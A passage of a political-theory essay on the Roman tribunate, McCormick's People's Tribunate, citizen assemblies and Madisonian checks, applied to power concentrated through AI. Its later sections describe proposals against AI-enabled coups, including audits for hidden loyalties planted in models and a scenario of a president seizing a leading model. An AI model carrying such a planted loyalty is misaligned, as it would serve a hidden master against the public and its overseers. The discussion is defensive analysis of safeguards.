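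Tiberius replaced the bill with a harsher one that offered no compensation. He also offered to use his own money to pay Octavius for his land. When this failed, he sealed the treasury and forbade the other magistrates to do any public business until the vote. On the day of the vote, supporters of the rich stole the voting urns. Two former consuls then begged Tiberius to take the dispute to the senate, where the wealthy members had enough influence to prevent a settlement.

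Tiberius finally asked the assembly to remove Octavius from office, a step that Plutarch calls illegal. Seventeen of the thirty-five tribes had voted for removal, one short of a majority, when Tiberius stopped the voting and pleaded with his friend again. Octavius had tears in his eyes, but then he looked at the wealthy men standing together in the crowd and refused to give way. The vote went ahead, one of Tiberius's freedmen dragged Octavius off the platform, and the land law passed.

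When Tiberius sought a second term, against custom, a group of senators and their attendants attacked his supporters with clubs and the legs of broken benches, killing him and more than 300 others. The senators' leader, Nasica, was another large holder of public land, and one of Tiberius's fellow tribunes struck the first blow. The senate then let the land distribution continue, hoping to calm the people.

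The removal of Octavius raised a problem that any similar office would face. A senator, Titus Annius, asked Tiberius whether, if Annius appealed to another tribune for protection against him, he would have that tribune removed too. Tiberius had no answer. In a later speech he argued that a tribune who took away the people's power to vote was no longer a tribune, whereas one who burned down the naval arsenal would still be a tribune, though a bad one.

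Both men had a point. A tribune cannot reliably protect an unpopular citizen if a majority can dismiss him on the spot, but if it cannot, the rich need to win over only one tribune in ten. Tiberius's brother Gaius later proposed a law to bar anyone the people had removed from office from holding office again, but Plutarch's *Life of Caius Gracchus* reports that he withdrew it at their mother's request.

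### Rich plebeians, Sulla and Augustus

Octavius could be a tribune because the law excluded patricians but not large landowners. Devereaux notes that wealthy plebeians had been prominent in the early struggle against the patricians, and in 367 BC they gained access to the highest offices. From then on, a rich plebeian could belong to the elite that tribunes were supposed to restrain. Crassus, the richest man in Rome in the first century BC, was a plebeian. The rule was also easy to evade. Clodius, born a patrician, became eligible in 59 BC by having a plebeian adopt him.

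The tribunate became a normal step in the careers of leading plebeians, although less prominent men continued to win it. Devereaux points out that both had reasons to be careful, since a young aristocrat needed the senate's goodwill to rise further and an unknown man would always be weaker than the former consuls he offended. Excluding the rich would have solved only part of this problem. Harting's rule, which excludes political elites as well as the rich, would have kept out Octavius but also Tiberius Gracchus, whose father had been consul twice and who drafted his land law with help from a serving consul.

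Powerful men also changed the office when it got in their way. Sulla, a general who had captured Rome with his own army, became dictator in 82 BC. He barred former tribunes from higher office, which made the post unattractive to ambitious men, and restricted their vetoes and their right to propose laws. As consuls in 70 BC, Pompey and Crassus restored the tribunes' powers. Within four years Pompey had obtained two enormous military commands through laws that friendly tribunes proposed.

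Augustus, the first emperor, was a patrician and could not be a tribune, so he was given the tribunes' powers without the office. Later emperors also held these powers, and Devereaux notes that they advertised them more than their military authority because they wanted to look like defenders of the people. Rome went on electing tribunes, but they no longer mattered.

### Did the tribunes bring down the Republic?

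Several ancient writers linked the tribunate to civil disorder or the pursuit of power. Florus, writing under the emperors, accused the tribunes of claiming to protect the plebs while seeking domination for themselves. Appian described the half-century after 133 BC as a series of crises and said that tribunes started most of them. Cicero, a leading politician of the Republic's last decades, wrote a dialogue in which his brother Quintus calls the office "born in sedition and for sedition".

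Russell (2015), in *The tribunate of the plebs as a magistracy of crisis*, gives good reasons to be cautious about this charge. Florus and Appian knew how the Republic had ended and credited the emperors with restoring peace, so they tended to see any conflict as a sign of collapse. They also left out most of the domestic politics between one notorious tribune and the next. Cicero had a personal grievance, since Clodius had driven him into exile. But in the same dialogue he gives himself the opposite argument, that tribunes make the people feel equal to their leaders and, because sensible members of the elite usually hold the office, keep popular anger under control. Russell suspects that Quintus's hostility was closer to Cicero's real opinion.

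Modern historians disagree about what went wrong. Peter Brunt blamed an elite that ignored ordinary people's grievances, while Christian Meier thought Romans could no longer imagine a different system. Russell observes that the tribunes could help with both problems, because they brought popular demands to the senate and forced political change. Other historians have described the tribunes mainly as a tool the elite used to settle its own disputes. Russell thinks that view goes too far, but she concedes that historians cannot prove from the ancient sources that the tribunes were effective.

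Tribunes did sometimes make matters worse. In 88 BC the tribune Sulpicius had the assembly take away Sulla's command, and Sulla responded by marching on Rome. But senators began the killing in 133 BC, and the tribunes had no means of stopping the generals who finally destroyed the Republic with their loyal armies.

### The provosts of Florence

Machiavelli thought that the fight over the Gracchi's land law had ruined Rome, but that Rome would have lost its liberty much sooner if the plebeians had not resisted the nobles. His draft constitution for Florence kept the idea of a popular guardian, in the form of provosts for the common people, but changed how it worked. He wrote it for the Medici, the banking family that had retaken control of the city in 1512, and it would have left them in charge for the rest of their lives.

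Under the plan, 65 leading citizens would serve for life and take turns as the city's chief governors, alongside a council of 200 and a Great Council of about 1,000. The provosts would come from the heads of the city's neighbourhood companies, and none of the 65 could serve as one. The governors could not meet without a provost present. The provost would have no vote, but he could halt a decision and appeal it to a larger council, and some appeals could go as far as the Great Council.

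This exclusion depended on who was already governing, not on birth, so a rich man outside the 65 could still have become a provost. But a provost working for the rich would have had less power than Octavius, because his objection would only have moved a decision to a larger group. The Medici never adopted the plan.

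## Modern proposals for citizen bodies, with and without the wealthy

John McCormick's People's Tribunate for the United States, which borrows from both the Roman tribune and Machiavelli's provost, would have 51 members who each served a single year. Besides the richest tenth of households, the lottery would leave out anyone who had made a career of public office. During their year the tribunes could:

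- veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision;
- call one national referendum on any subject, which would make federal law if the voters approved;
- start impeachment proceedings against one federal official from each of the three branches of government.

Camila Vergara describes the voting rules in her doctoral dissertation, *Assembling the Plebeian Republic* (Vergara Gonzalez, 2019). A simple majority of the tribunes could veto, but an impeachment would need three quarters of them, or 39 votes, and the Senate would still try the case. Congress could declare a law passed by referendum unconstitutional and strike it down by a two-thirds vote in both houses.

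McCormick told the political theorists Jubb and White, who interviewed him about the idea, that it was only a sketch, meant to make the Roman office look less foreign to modern readers. He chose a lottery because he thinks elections favour the rich. In *Greater, more honorable and more useful to the republic*, he argues that wealth helps people build a reputation, look distinguished and speak well in public, so voters tend to choose wealthy candidates. The rich can also fund poorer candidates who will serve their interests. James Madison expected elections over large territories to pick the "best" statesmen, and McCormick (2011), in *Post-Electoral Republics and the People's Tribunate Revived*, treats this as a sign of how aristocratic elections are.

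Winters (2012), in *Machiavellian Democracy by John P. McCormick*, imagines that such tribunes could have vetoed the extension of George W. Bush's tax cuts, held a referendum on public health insurance, or brought charges against the heads of banks after the crash of 2008.

The last example goes beyond the powers on McCormick's list. His tribunes could impeach federal officials and veto government actions, but they could not impeach a banker or veto a company's actions. If the owner of a dominant AI company cut off a newspaper, the tribunes could act against the company only by calling their one referendum of the year and persuading voters to pass a law.

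According to Vergara, McCormick has since proposed letting large citizen juries sentence officials and wealthy private citizens to death for corruption, because the rich can too easily escape prison or exile. He would exempt the poor from execution. Vergara objects that rich conspirators would then have a reason to recruit poor people, who would risk less if caught. A tribunate doesn't depend on this proposal, and most people who want a tribunate will probably prefer one without it.

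### Linked tribunates, reserved seats and local assemblies

McCormick's fifty-one tribunes, with three vetoes, could watch only a small part of a modern government. The theorists Gordon Arlen and Enzo Rossi propose several linked tribunates instead. As Harting describes their plan, each would be an assembly drawn by lot that excludes the wealthy and oversees one policy area where the rich are especially likely to have influence. Each would have powers similar to those of McCormick's tribunes. One might oversee taxation, for example, and another AI. Members could learn one subject properly instead of having to oversee all of government, but a company with an interest in that subject would know exactly whom to lobby.

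Lawrence Hamilton, who writes with South Africa after apartheid in mind, would reserve a quarter of the seats in parliament for the least powerful groups and let them vote with everyone else for the rest. In a parliament of 400, a party of the poor that held all 100 reserved seats would need 101 of the other 300, or about a third, for a majority. Without reserved seats, it would need 201 of the 400.

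Vergara doubts that the 100 would vote together, because people without privileges do not always elect someone who will challenge those who have them. She also objects that most citizens would have two votes and the rich only one. Hamilton also wants a tribunate drawn by lot from dominated groups. Vergara asks what would happen if it vetoed a law that the reserved members had supported, since both could claim to speak for the same people.

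Her own plan would involve far more of the population. Anyone who had lived in a district for a year, citizen or not, could join a local assembly of about 600 active members. The assemblies would meet on three public holidays a year, and those who attended would receive pay, food and childcare. A council drawn by lot from volunteers would set each assembly's agenda.

If a third of the assemblies in a district supported a motion, all the assemblies in the city or county would consider it, and it could reach the state and national levels the same way. A majority of assemblies could repeal a law or overturn a decision by any branch of government. Vergara estimates that a national motion would take four to 20 months.

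A tribunate chosen by lot would enforce these decisions and investigate corruption. If the government refused to comply, the tribunate could take command of the state's "forces of order", on the assumption that they would obey it.

Vergara admits the rich to her assemblies but not the people who govern. She would keep out public officials and their staff, judges, lobbyists, military commanders and religious leaders. She has several reasons for drawing the line there instead of at wealth:

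- Money helps people to dominate others but is not the same thing as the power to do so.
- Any cut-off would be arbitrary, since someone could be too rich to take part one year and eligible the next.
- Nobody chooses to be born into a rich or poor family, and political rights that depend on wealth would harden the difference between them.
- Exclusion would offend wealthy people who might have supported the assemblies, and make the rest fight harder against them.
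- Once the people who govern were out, the remaining rich would be too few to have much influence.

Of these reasons, the one about numbers is the easiest to test, and a later part of this section tests it on McCormick's 51 seats. Vergara's alternative has a weakness in an economy that runs on AI, because it isn't clear that her list would exclude the head of an AI company, who may hold no public office and may employ lobbyists without being one. But she also wants the constitution to cap how much wealth anyone can accumulate, which would limit that person's power.

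### Harting's defence of exclusion

Egalitarians who insist on equal political rights in all circumstances would reject a body closed to the rich even if it helped everyone else. Harting calls this the political equality objection, and his answer has four steps:

1. In societies divided by class, a wealthy minority can dominate politics even though everyone has the same formal rights, and the usual institutions have failed to prevent this.
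2. Equal formal rights belong to a just democracy, but they should not rule out every remedy in a society that is far from just.
3. Bodies closed to the wealthy would give other citizens an effective way to resist, and may be necessary for it.
4. Where resisting domination and keeping formal rights perfectly equal conflict, resistance should therefore come first.

The second and fourth steps need the most philosophical defence, and Harting supports them with the political theorist Alex Gourevitch's argument about strikes. Suppose workers can win a strike only by occupying their factory. The law then cannot fully protect both their right to strike and the owner's right to his property. Gourevitch argues that the right to strike should prevail because the property rights help to keep the workers oppressed. Harting reasons that equal access to every public body should likewise give way if insisting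 on it leaves most people with little say.

Readers who think strikers may never occupy a factory will not accept the comparison. Even for readers who think they sometimes may, the argument is incomplete. Gourevitch's strikers occupy the factory because milder methods would fail. For the cases to match, milder methods would also have to fail against the rich, including a lottery open to everyone. Harting does not compare such a lottery with class-specific bodies. He says only that class-specific bodies "might be necessary", and he grants that they might not work.

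Harting takes more seriously another objection, which he calls the class divisions entrenchment objection. Most supporters of such bodies believe that conflict between the few and the many is permanent, so they treat the bodies as permanent too. But if a constitution always sorts citizens into wealthy and non-wealthy, people may come to believe that there must always be a wealthy class. It would also mean permanently giving up on full political equality.

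Harting's opponents could reply that a society without oligarchs is impossible, so a permanent tribunate is the best anyone can hope for. They often cite the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's claim that a small group ends up running every large organisation. Harting responds that later sociologists have found complex organisations that avoided this, where members had real means to take part. He adds that supporters of a tribunate often also want a generous basic income and a ceiling on wealth, and he asks why anyone would still need a body closed to the rich if those policies worked.

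He concludes that class-specific bodies should be temporary and should try to remove the conditions that justify them. They would need more power over the economy than McCormick gives his tribunes. For example, a large majority of the members might be able to call a referendum on taking "strategically important property" into public ownership, with or without compensation. Data centres would be an obvious candidate in an AI economy. About every ten years, the members or an independent group of citizens would report on whether the body had reduced the political privileges of wealth, and the public would vote to keep, change or abolish it.

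A review is sensible because temporary institutions often outlive their purpose. Harting gives the example of Max Adler, an Austrian Marxist who in 1919 proposed a working-class senate alongside the ordinary parliament. Adler was sure that socialist parties would win parliament and that the senate would then disappear, and he had no plan in case they lost.

But the review also gives wealthy opponents a date to plan around. Harting says that a body that does not achieve its purpose should be abolished. Opponents could obstruct the tribunate for ten years, present its lack of results as proof of failure, and spend heavily on the referendum. The review would work better if it distinguished a tribunate that used its powers badly from one that was unable to use them.

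### Objections to the design

Even someone who accepts Harting's argument might doubt that McCormick's tribunes would be effective. Vermeule argues in *Power to the People* that because the tribunes can veto only one law a year, a Congress friendly to the rich could pass two bad ones and be sure that one would survive. Vergara thinks the limit is a tactical concession to the powerful, meant to give ordinary citizens some power at first so that they can gain more later.

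Whether they could get further depends on who may widen the tribunes' powers, and accounts of the plan differ on this. According to Harting, the tribunes could propose the change by a two-thirds vote and put it to a national referendum. Vergara writes that it would take a large majority in the House of Representatives, in which case the politicians the tribunes were supposed to check would have to agree to it.

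Allowing more vetoes would defeat the trick but add delay. Congress, the president and the courts can already block one another, and a reviewer of McCormick's book, writing on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, asks whether the United States needs another veto at all. The extra delay would be small with three vetoes a year but might not be with thirty.

*Why don't philosophers propose institutional reforms?* addresses this problem with "neo-tribunes", also drawn by lot, who could not veto a law but could call a referendum to repeal it. If the public rejected three of their referendums, a new group would replace them all. This would discourage reckless use of the power without setting a fixed limit, and voters would make the final decision. The plan does not exclude the rich.

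Another worry is that the tribunes would be amateurs. McCormick cites evidence that ordinary citizens reach well-informed judgements when given good information, including conflicting information, and time to discuss it. The reviewer accepts this but asks how beginners would know which experts to invite. He suggests that organisers supply experts from opposing sides, as the political scientist James Fishkin does in his deliberative polls, which gather a random sample of people to discuss an issue.

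Vermeule expects the rich to influence the tribunes through these experts more than through bribes. McCormick would choose experts who are as non-partisan as possible. Vermeule does not think this is enough, because experts from both parties may share the assumptions of the elite. He is right, and picking one expert from each party would not solve the problem either. It would help if the tribunes had their own research staff and could call witnesses from outside the usual circles, such as workers whose employer had replaced them with AI. It is harder to say whether amateurs could learn enough about AI in time to act.

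The reviewer also thinks 51 people are too few to represent a country, and a simple calculation supports him. If 55% of the public favoured a law, there would be roughly a one in four chance that most of a random group of 51 opposed it. The tribunes might then veto it. With a group of 500, the chance of a majority opposing the law would fall to about 1%.

The tribunes might not act against the rich, either. McCormick expects them to block laws that favour oligarchs, but Vergara points out that a lottery might produce a majority more interested in restricting the rights of women or minorities. Supporters of the tribunate have to accept that ordinary people will sometimes use it for purposes they dislike.

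In *Machiavellian democratic innovations*, a response to McCormick's book, Graham Smith and David Owen (2011) question whether a new institution is necessary. Jubb and White put one of Smith and Owen's points to McCormick, that trade unions and labour parties could do the work of a tribunate. He called it an excellent point and added newspapers as another example, noting that some American papers had named themselves after the Roman office. But he replied that unions and the free press had both weakened over the last generation, and that ordinary people should have their own branch of government. AI might strengthen his reply, since a union has little to bargain with if the employer no longer needs its members.

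Vermeule adds that the American government already takes advice from many groups that include ordinary citizens. For instance, a federal commission on childhood vaccines must have members from the general public. These groups may well improve decisions, but agencies can ignore their advice, while a tribune's veto would be binding.

His last objection is that if the rich control politics as firmly as McCormick believes, they will probably stop anyone from creating a tribunate. McCormick hopes for an experiment, and Harting defers the question of who might create such bodies. In the traditional story, Rome's patricians accepted the tribunes because they needed plebeian soldiers. Any modern campaign would need comparable leverage and would have to use it before AI eliminated it.

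### Lotteries open to everyone

Carvalho, writing with AI in mind, proposes filling some seats in the legislature by lot from the whole population. He keeps McCormick's lottery but does not exclude the wealthy. The chosen citizens could vote on every bill, whereas McCormick's would hold a separate office with a few vetoes. Carvalho's citizens would need elected members' support to pass anything unless they held a majority of the seats.

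Governments have tried a milder measure, the citizens' assembly, in which people chosen largely at random spend weeks or months hearing evidence and debating, then make recommendations. None of the assemblies described here excluded the wealthy.

British Columbia, in Canada, set up an assembly of 160 citizens in 2004 to consider how the province should elect its legislature. The assembly had one man and one woman from each electoral district, plus two Indigenous members. After almost a year of work, it voted 146 to 7 to recommend a more proportional system. The government had promised a referendum on the assembly's proposal, with 60% of the vote needed to pass. The proposal got 57.7% in 2005. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39%, and the province kept its old system.

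Ireland's assembly had more effect. In 2016 the government asked 99 citizens, with a judge as chair, to consider several subjects, including the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. After five weekends of hearings, 64% of them voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied their recommendations, the government called a referendum, and 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban in 2018. Parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

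Both assemblies handled a difficult subject competently, which is good evidence against the charge of amateurism. In Ireland the members' views were also close to those of the voters. But both governments had chosen the question and could decide what to do with the answer. Neither assembly was trying to take power or money from people determined to keep it. Electoral reform does threaten politicians, and that reform failed, although voters made the final decision.

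Belgium applied the method to AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly chosen people met over three weekends to discuss how Europe should develop and regulate the technology. They too could only advise, so their work provides little evidence about whether such a body could force an AI company to comply.

### How many rich people would a lottery select?

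Harting's argument is stronger if a lottery open to everyone would leave the wealthy with a lot of influence. If McCormick's 51-seat tribunate had no exclusion rule and any adult could be drawn, an average of 5.1 members would come from the richest tenth. At least one member almost always would, since the chance of drawing none is 0.9^51, or about 0.5%.

The richest tenth would almost never hold a majority. That takes 26 seats, and their chance of holding that many is about one in five trillion. An impeachment is easier to block because it needs 39 votes, so 13 members can stop it. The richest tenth would have about a one in 800 chance each year of holding 13 or more seats.

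The richest tenth also includes many people who have little in common with the owner of an AI company, such as doctors and couples with two good salaries. The chance that the 51 would include anyone from the richest thousandth is about 5% in any year and about 40% over ten years. All these figures assume that the people chosen agree to serve. In practice many would refuse, and a billionaire with a company to run might be especially likely to refuse.

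Excluding the rich matters much less in a lottery than in an election, where they can use their money and connections to win far more than a tenth of the seats. McCormick's lottery already prevents most of the overrepresentation that his exclusion rule is meant to prevent. Rome's elected tribunes included rich men like Octavius, and rich candidates could win Hamilton's reserved seats too, so those seats need a rule about who may stand or vote.

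### What exclusion adds, and what it leaves untouched

The rule could still change how members deliberate. Five confident people who are used to running meetings can influence the other 46, especially on subjects such as tax and finance. In a passage Vergara quotes, Smith and Owen argue that it is hard to challenge ideas that favour the elite while members of the elite are taking part. They also suggest that a body without the wealthy would help show what the public would think if it could consider a question free of their influence.

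Vergara accepts the worry but replies that wealth is a poor guide to how well someone can argue for the interests of the rich. A retired teacher who admires billionaires may be more persuasive than a shy heiress. Researchers could test the two claims by giving the same question to several assemblies, some with rich members and some without, and comparing their decisions. This would be cheap to try with advisory assemblies, and it would provide the comparison that Harting's argument lacks.

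An office closed to the rich would also remind people every year that wealth can threaten a republic. McCormick told Jubb and White that the greatest obstacle to his kind of politics is that modern citizens do not distrust the political influence of the rich as Romans and Florentines did. Even Vergara concedes that a fight over the rule would strengthen ordinary people's sense of being a class. Whether that is an advantage depends on the answer to the entrenchment objection, because the rule would also present society as two fixed camps. The rich might also oppose a body that they would have tolerated if they could join it.

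Neither benefit would stop the rich from influencing the tribunes from outside. A company could still lobby them, pay for the studies their experts cite, or advertise to the public before a referendum. If the tribunes used the company's AI to summarise evidence, the company might be able to influence them without contacting them. These methods would work just as well whether the tribunes were 51 people of modest means or a group that included five rich people.

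Bribery might even become easier. Bribing 13 tribunes to block an impeachment would cost $13 million at a million dollars each, a small sum for a dominant AI company, and the money would mean more to a nurse than to someone who was already rich. The one-year term gives some protection, because a briber would have to start again with each new group of tribunes. McCormick would also have corrupt tribunes prosecuted after they left office, but the reviewer of his book thinks they could easily hide the money in offshore accounts.

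The reviewer would prefer a chamber of several hundred people who vote in secret. A briber would then have to pay far more people and could never check whether they had voted as agreed. Secret voting would make it harder to hold members to account, but people chosen by lot for a single term do not face re-election anyway. Secret voting would also protect the chamber whether or not it included the rich.

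## The case for checks that treat all citizens alike

Many countries have lived for generations under elections, courts and divided government, while no modern country has been governed with a tribunate. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, credit these established institutions, along with individual rights, open markets and a free press, with making societies richer, more inventive and better at recovering from shocks. Some of the effect may run the other way, since rich countries can more easily afford honest courts. Even so, defenders of class-neutral checks can reasonably argue from this record that countries should repair and extend the checks they have before trying a tribunate, whose main precedent is Roman.

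### Madison's two mechanisms

James Madison set out the theory behind these checks in two newspaper essays, which he wrote to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the federal Constitution.

The first, *The Federalist 10* (1787), is about factions. Madison defined a faction as any group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, whose shared passion or interest sets them against the rights of others. He knew that property often caused factions. He wrote that people with and without property had always had different interests, as had creditors and debtors, and that landowners, manufacturers, merchants and bankers also wanted different things from the law. Madison therefore took class into account, but he described many economic groups rather than Machiavelli's two.

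Madison's remedy for an oppressive majority was a large country. If a small republic has three groups of equal size, any two can combine to plunder the third. In a republic with 21 such groups, 11 would have to agree on whom to plunder. He thought a majority made up of many groups was less likely to share a motive for oppression, and would find it harder to act together if it did.

In the same essay, he dealt with oppressive minorities much more briefly, arguing that the majority can outvote them. He accepted that a minority might obstruct the government or cause disorder, but thought it could not pass its plans into law. This half of the theory is the weaker one when applied to AI, because the owners of AI companies are a tiny minority who might not need a law to carry out their plans. AI could also weaken the protection that comes from size. A politician with exclusive access to very persuasive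 AI could send each of the 21 groups a different message and assemble a majority that would never have formed otherwise.

Madison's defenders can reply that the rich are divided into factions too. Saint-Paul's oligarchs, for example, disagreed about taxes depending on what they sold.

The second essay, *The Federalist 51* (1788), is about government offices. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. Each branch also needed legal powers to resist the others, and its members needed selfish reasons to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who lets a president spend money without permission loses some of her own power over the budget, so she has a reason to object even if she cares only about her own importance.

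Elected legislatures tended to dominate the other branches, so Madison wanted to split them into two chambers elected by different methods. Judges needed special qualifications, which justified letting other branches choose them. Permanent tenure would soon free them from any loyalty to whoever had chosen them. Dividing power between the national government and the states added what he called a "double security".

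### What each check can stop

Some checks can block an action outright, while others can only slow it down or tell people about it.

| Check | What it can stop | What it can only delay or expose |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | An illegal order, if the people carrying it out obey the judge | Harm that happens before the ruling, or that nobody can undo |
| Legislature | Spending, laws and appointments that need its consent | Action that a president can take with existing money and powers |
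| State governments | The use of their own police, records and staff | Anything the national government can do with its own staff |
| Free press | Nothing directly | Secret plans, by warning people who can act |
| Elections | An official's next term, if the official accepts the result | Anything the official does before election day |

The US Supreme Court successfully checked presidential power in 1952. That April, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman took control of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. About eight weeks later, the Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. The Court had no troops to enforce its decision, but Truman and his officials accepted it.

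Under federalism, states can often check the national government by refusing to help it. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order local sheriffs to run background checks on people buying guns. The national government could still run the checks, but it had to use its own staff. This protection would be weaker against a government with a large AI workforce, which would rarely need help from local officials.

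### Equal rights and unpopular people

Harting would allow exceptions to equal formal rights when those rights leave most people with little influence. Defenders of class-neutral checks think Harting underestimates how much equal rights help people whom the majority dislikes.

If every adult can vote and hold office, no official has to decide which citizens are a danger to the republic, as someone must under an exclusion rule. To exclude the richest tenth, for example, an official must value shares, houses and family trusts. A government could press that official to place a hostile publisher just above the cutoff and a friendly one just below it.

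A wealth rule could also fall mainly on an ethnic minority without mentioning it. People of Indian descent owned a large share of Uganda's businesses before Idi Amin expelled them in 1972. Such a rule would have excluded far more of them than of their neighbours, and politicians who resented them could have presented the rule as a defence of equality.

Class distinctions also set a dangerous precedent. Soviet Russia's 1918 constitution denied the vote to private traders, people who hired labour for profit and those who lived on investment income. The same article excluded monks, clergy and former agents of the tsarist police. Once political rights depended on belonging to a trusted class, the government could declare other groups untrustworthy as well.

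The comparison is only partly fair to McCormick. The Bolsheviks were building a one-party state and took away the vote altogether, whereas McCormick would close one body to the rich and leave their other political rights alone. Democracies also have narrow exclusions that have not spread, such as the rule that an American president must be at least 35. The argument from precedent is strongest against a rule that legislators can easily change, and weaker against a fixed percentage in a constitution that is hard to amend.

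Madison also distrusted special guardians. He wrote that a society could protect minorities by creating a power independent of the majority, such as a hereditary king, but that this power might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone. A tribunate drawn by lot each year is very different from a king, but a president whose AI workforce let him govern without anyone's cooperation would be much closer to one.

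Madison also thought that powerful factions would come to want a government that protected the weak, because they could not be sure of staying powerful. Forethought applies similar reasoning to AI. Neither a president nor the head of an AI company knows who will get the first chance to seize power, so both have reason to support limits on everyone. This reasoning holds only while the outcome is uncertain. A company confident of its lead would have less reason to agree, which is an argument for writing the rules early.

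### Extending the checks to AI

Forethought's remedies are mostly meant to let several people see what powerful AI is doing and stop it. The first are rules that government AI should follow the law and should not serve a party's interests. These rules could go into legislation, and also into companies' contracts to sell AI to the government, because a government cannot rewrite a contract on its own.

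For military AI, Forethought proposes dividing command so that nobody can direct enough machines to stage a coup. One way is to give many officers small groups of machines, so that a general still has to persuade the officers. Another is to require several people to approve any order to a large group, perhaps with a court able to veto it. Building the AI to refuse unlawful orders would make a coup harder still.

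Governments should also buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one company with a hidden agenda could not control the whole force. The suppliers' underlying AI has to come from different developers too, because if two robot makers design their machines with the same company's AI, that company might be able to plant a loyalty in both.

Audits for hidden loyalties depend on how much the auditors can see. In one experiment that Forethought cites, teams with access to a model's training data identified its hidden objective, while a team that could only use the model from outside did not. Forethought would therefore give independent auditors the training data and, ideally, the code and a record of its changes. Inside the company, different teams would handle different stages of training, and several people would review the code, so that several people would have to conspire to plant a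 loyalty.

The remedy closest to Madison's approach is shared access. Executive officials and legislators from all major parties would learn what the strongest systems can do and how their developers use them, and would have access to AI that is good at strategy. If a president's AI found a loophole in the constitution, the opposition's AI might also find it in time to close it. Forethought would restrict some systems to a smaller group, such as AI that designs weapons, which terrorists could use. Several public bodies would monitor how that group uses them.

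Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but argues that removing some would require another party's consent, and that many people who seize power are opportunists who would never have created the opportunity themselves. The point about opportunists is convincing for an official who drifts into abusing power, but less convincing for one who has planned it for years. Forethought also warns that rules that slow down ordinary work will give a powerful leader an excuse to scrap them.

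*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a bigger change in how people think about AI. It would treat some AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and companies. It does not claim that these systems are persons or have minds. It argues that systems which screen job applicants, decide on loans and select what people read already affect society on the scale of an institution.

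They then look for ways in which each of the four can limit the others. The public can refuse to use an AI system, the state can ban it or switch it off, and the company that owns it can restrict what it is able to do. Their "Madisonian architecture" would add:

- a right for local communities to veto the use of an AI system in their area;
- competition between public, private and open-source developers;
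- expiry dates on any authority given to AI, so that someone has to renew it;
- independent oversight bodies that can demand documents and testimony;
- publicly owned AI infrastructure, so that the state does not depend on companies.

These ideas are useful, but they do not depend on the theory of a fourth power, which could be misleading. Madison's officials check one another because they want different things. A company and the AI it owns usually work towards the same goals, and anyone who counted them as rival powers might overlook the owner who controls both. The theory fits better when AI does something its owner did not intend.

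Bullock and colleagues also worry that a government might become too weak. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The corridor lies between a state so strong that it suppresses society and one too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. AI could push a country either way, by making surveillance cheaper or by giving companies and criminals abilities that a slow government cannot match. Restraining the state is therefore not enough, because a government too weak to audit an AI company cannot protect people from it.

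They also describe a danger that courts are badly placed to prevent. Many laws work tolerably only because officials seldom enforce them to the letter. Human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs, for example, but Tesla had to recall self-driving software in 2022 for doing the same. If AI could detect every minor offence, a president could prosecute his critics for things they had really done, and a judge who asked only whether they had broken the law would have to convict them. Bullock and colleagues hope that automatic enforcement will push legislatures to fix outdated laws. It would be safer for legislatures to fix them before the government has the technology.

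They also don't think free institutions maintain themselves. They cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Carvalho expects AI to remove this kind of leverage.

### A president who wants sole control

Suppose a president announces that the country's most capable AI model is too dangerous to leave with a private company. He orders the company to give the model to a new agency, whose director answers only to him, and to cut off everyone else's access, including the legislature's. Forethought describes a similar scenario, in which the head of state uses AI to win elections, watch the population and sue his opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, claims emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature.

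The company can refuse and ask a court for an urgent order. The court can stop the plan if the judge acts before the transfer and the president's officials obey. After the transfer, a court can do much less than it did in the steel case, because an agency can keep a copy of a model it returns, which Truman could not do with the mills. The judge could order the agency to delete the copy but would need independent inspectors to check that it had.

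The legislature can refuse to fund the agency. This is a serious threat, because running a very capable model across a government takes a lot of chips and electricity. But cutting off funds would probably take months to have much effect, and the president might find money elsewhere in the budget. The legislature could also ban the transfer by law. In the United States, the president could veto the ban, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

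State governments cannot recover the model, but they can refuse to connect their police records and electoral rolls to it, and they can buy their own AI from someone else. The president would then know less about the population and have fewer people working for him.

Journalists can reveal a planned coup if somebody tells them about it. An agency with 2,000 employees has far more people who might do so than one where 20 employees supervise thousands of AI workers. Forethought proposes protecting whistleblowers by law and having AI systems alert outsiders if anyone asks for help with a coup.

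Voters can remove the president, but they might have to wait up to four years, and he could use the model in his campaign.

If one AI company is far ahead of the others, the president can get a lasting advantage with a single order to seize it. If its rivals are only a few months behind, the legislature, the states and the opposition can all use comparable AI, and the president has to seize several companies, which would take longer and alarm more people.

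The checks are therefore much stronger if they apply before the model is transferred. A law passed in advance could require the legislature's consent to any transfer and let the opposition see a record of how the agency used the model. If a government did put AI development into a single project, Forethought suggests letting several companies sell access to what the project produces, and possibly requiring the legislature to approve its leaders.

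### When one party holds every branch

Madison expected members of Congress to defend its powers. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that members mostly defend their party instead. Legislators from the president's party depend on his popularity for re-election, so they have little reason to investigate him when they control the legislature. An opposition majority has strong reason to do so. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* reports that the article extended this point to courts, expecting them to restrain a national majority only when government was divided.

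This is a serious problem for the example above. A president whose party held both chambers could probably get the agency funded, and his supporters might even approve of the seizure.

The problem takes different forms in other countries. The legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum argues, in an abstract on Election Law Blog, that parties and electoral systems can reverse a constitution's choice to separate or unite the branches of government. A prime minister leading a coalition of four quarrelling parties may face more resistance than a president with a loyal party. Levy (2022), in *The 31st Annual McDonald Lecture in Constitutional Studies*, argues that party competition has reshaped the separation of powers and left constitutional democracy more vulnerable.

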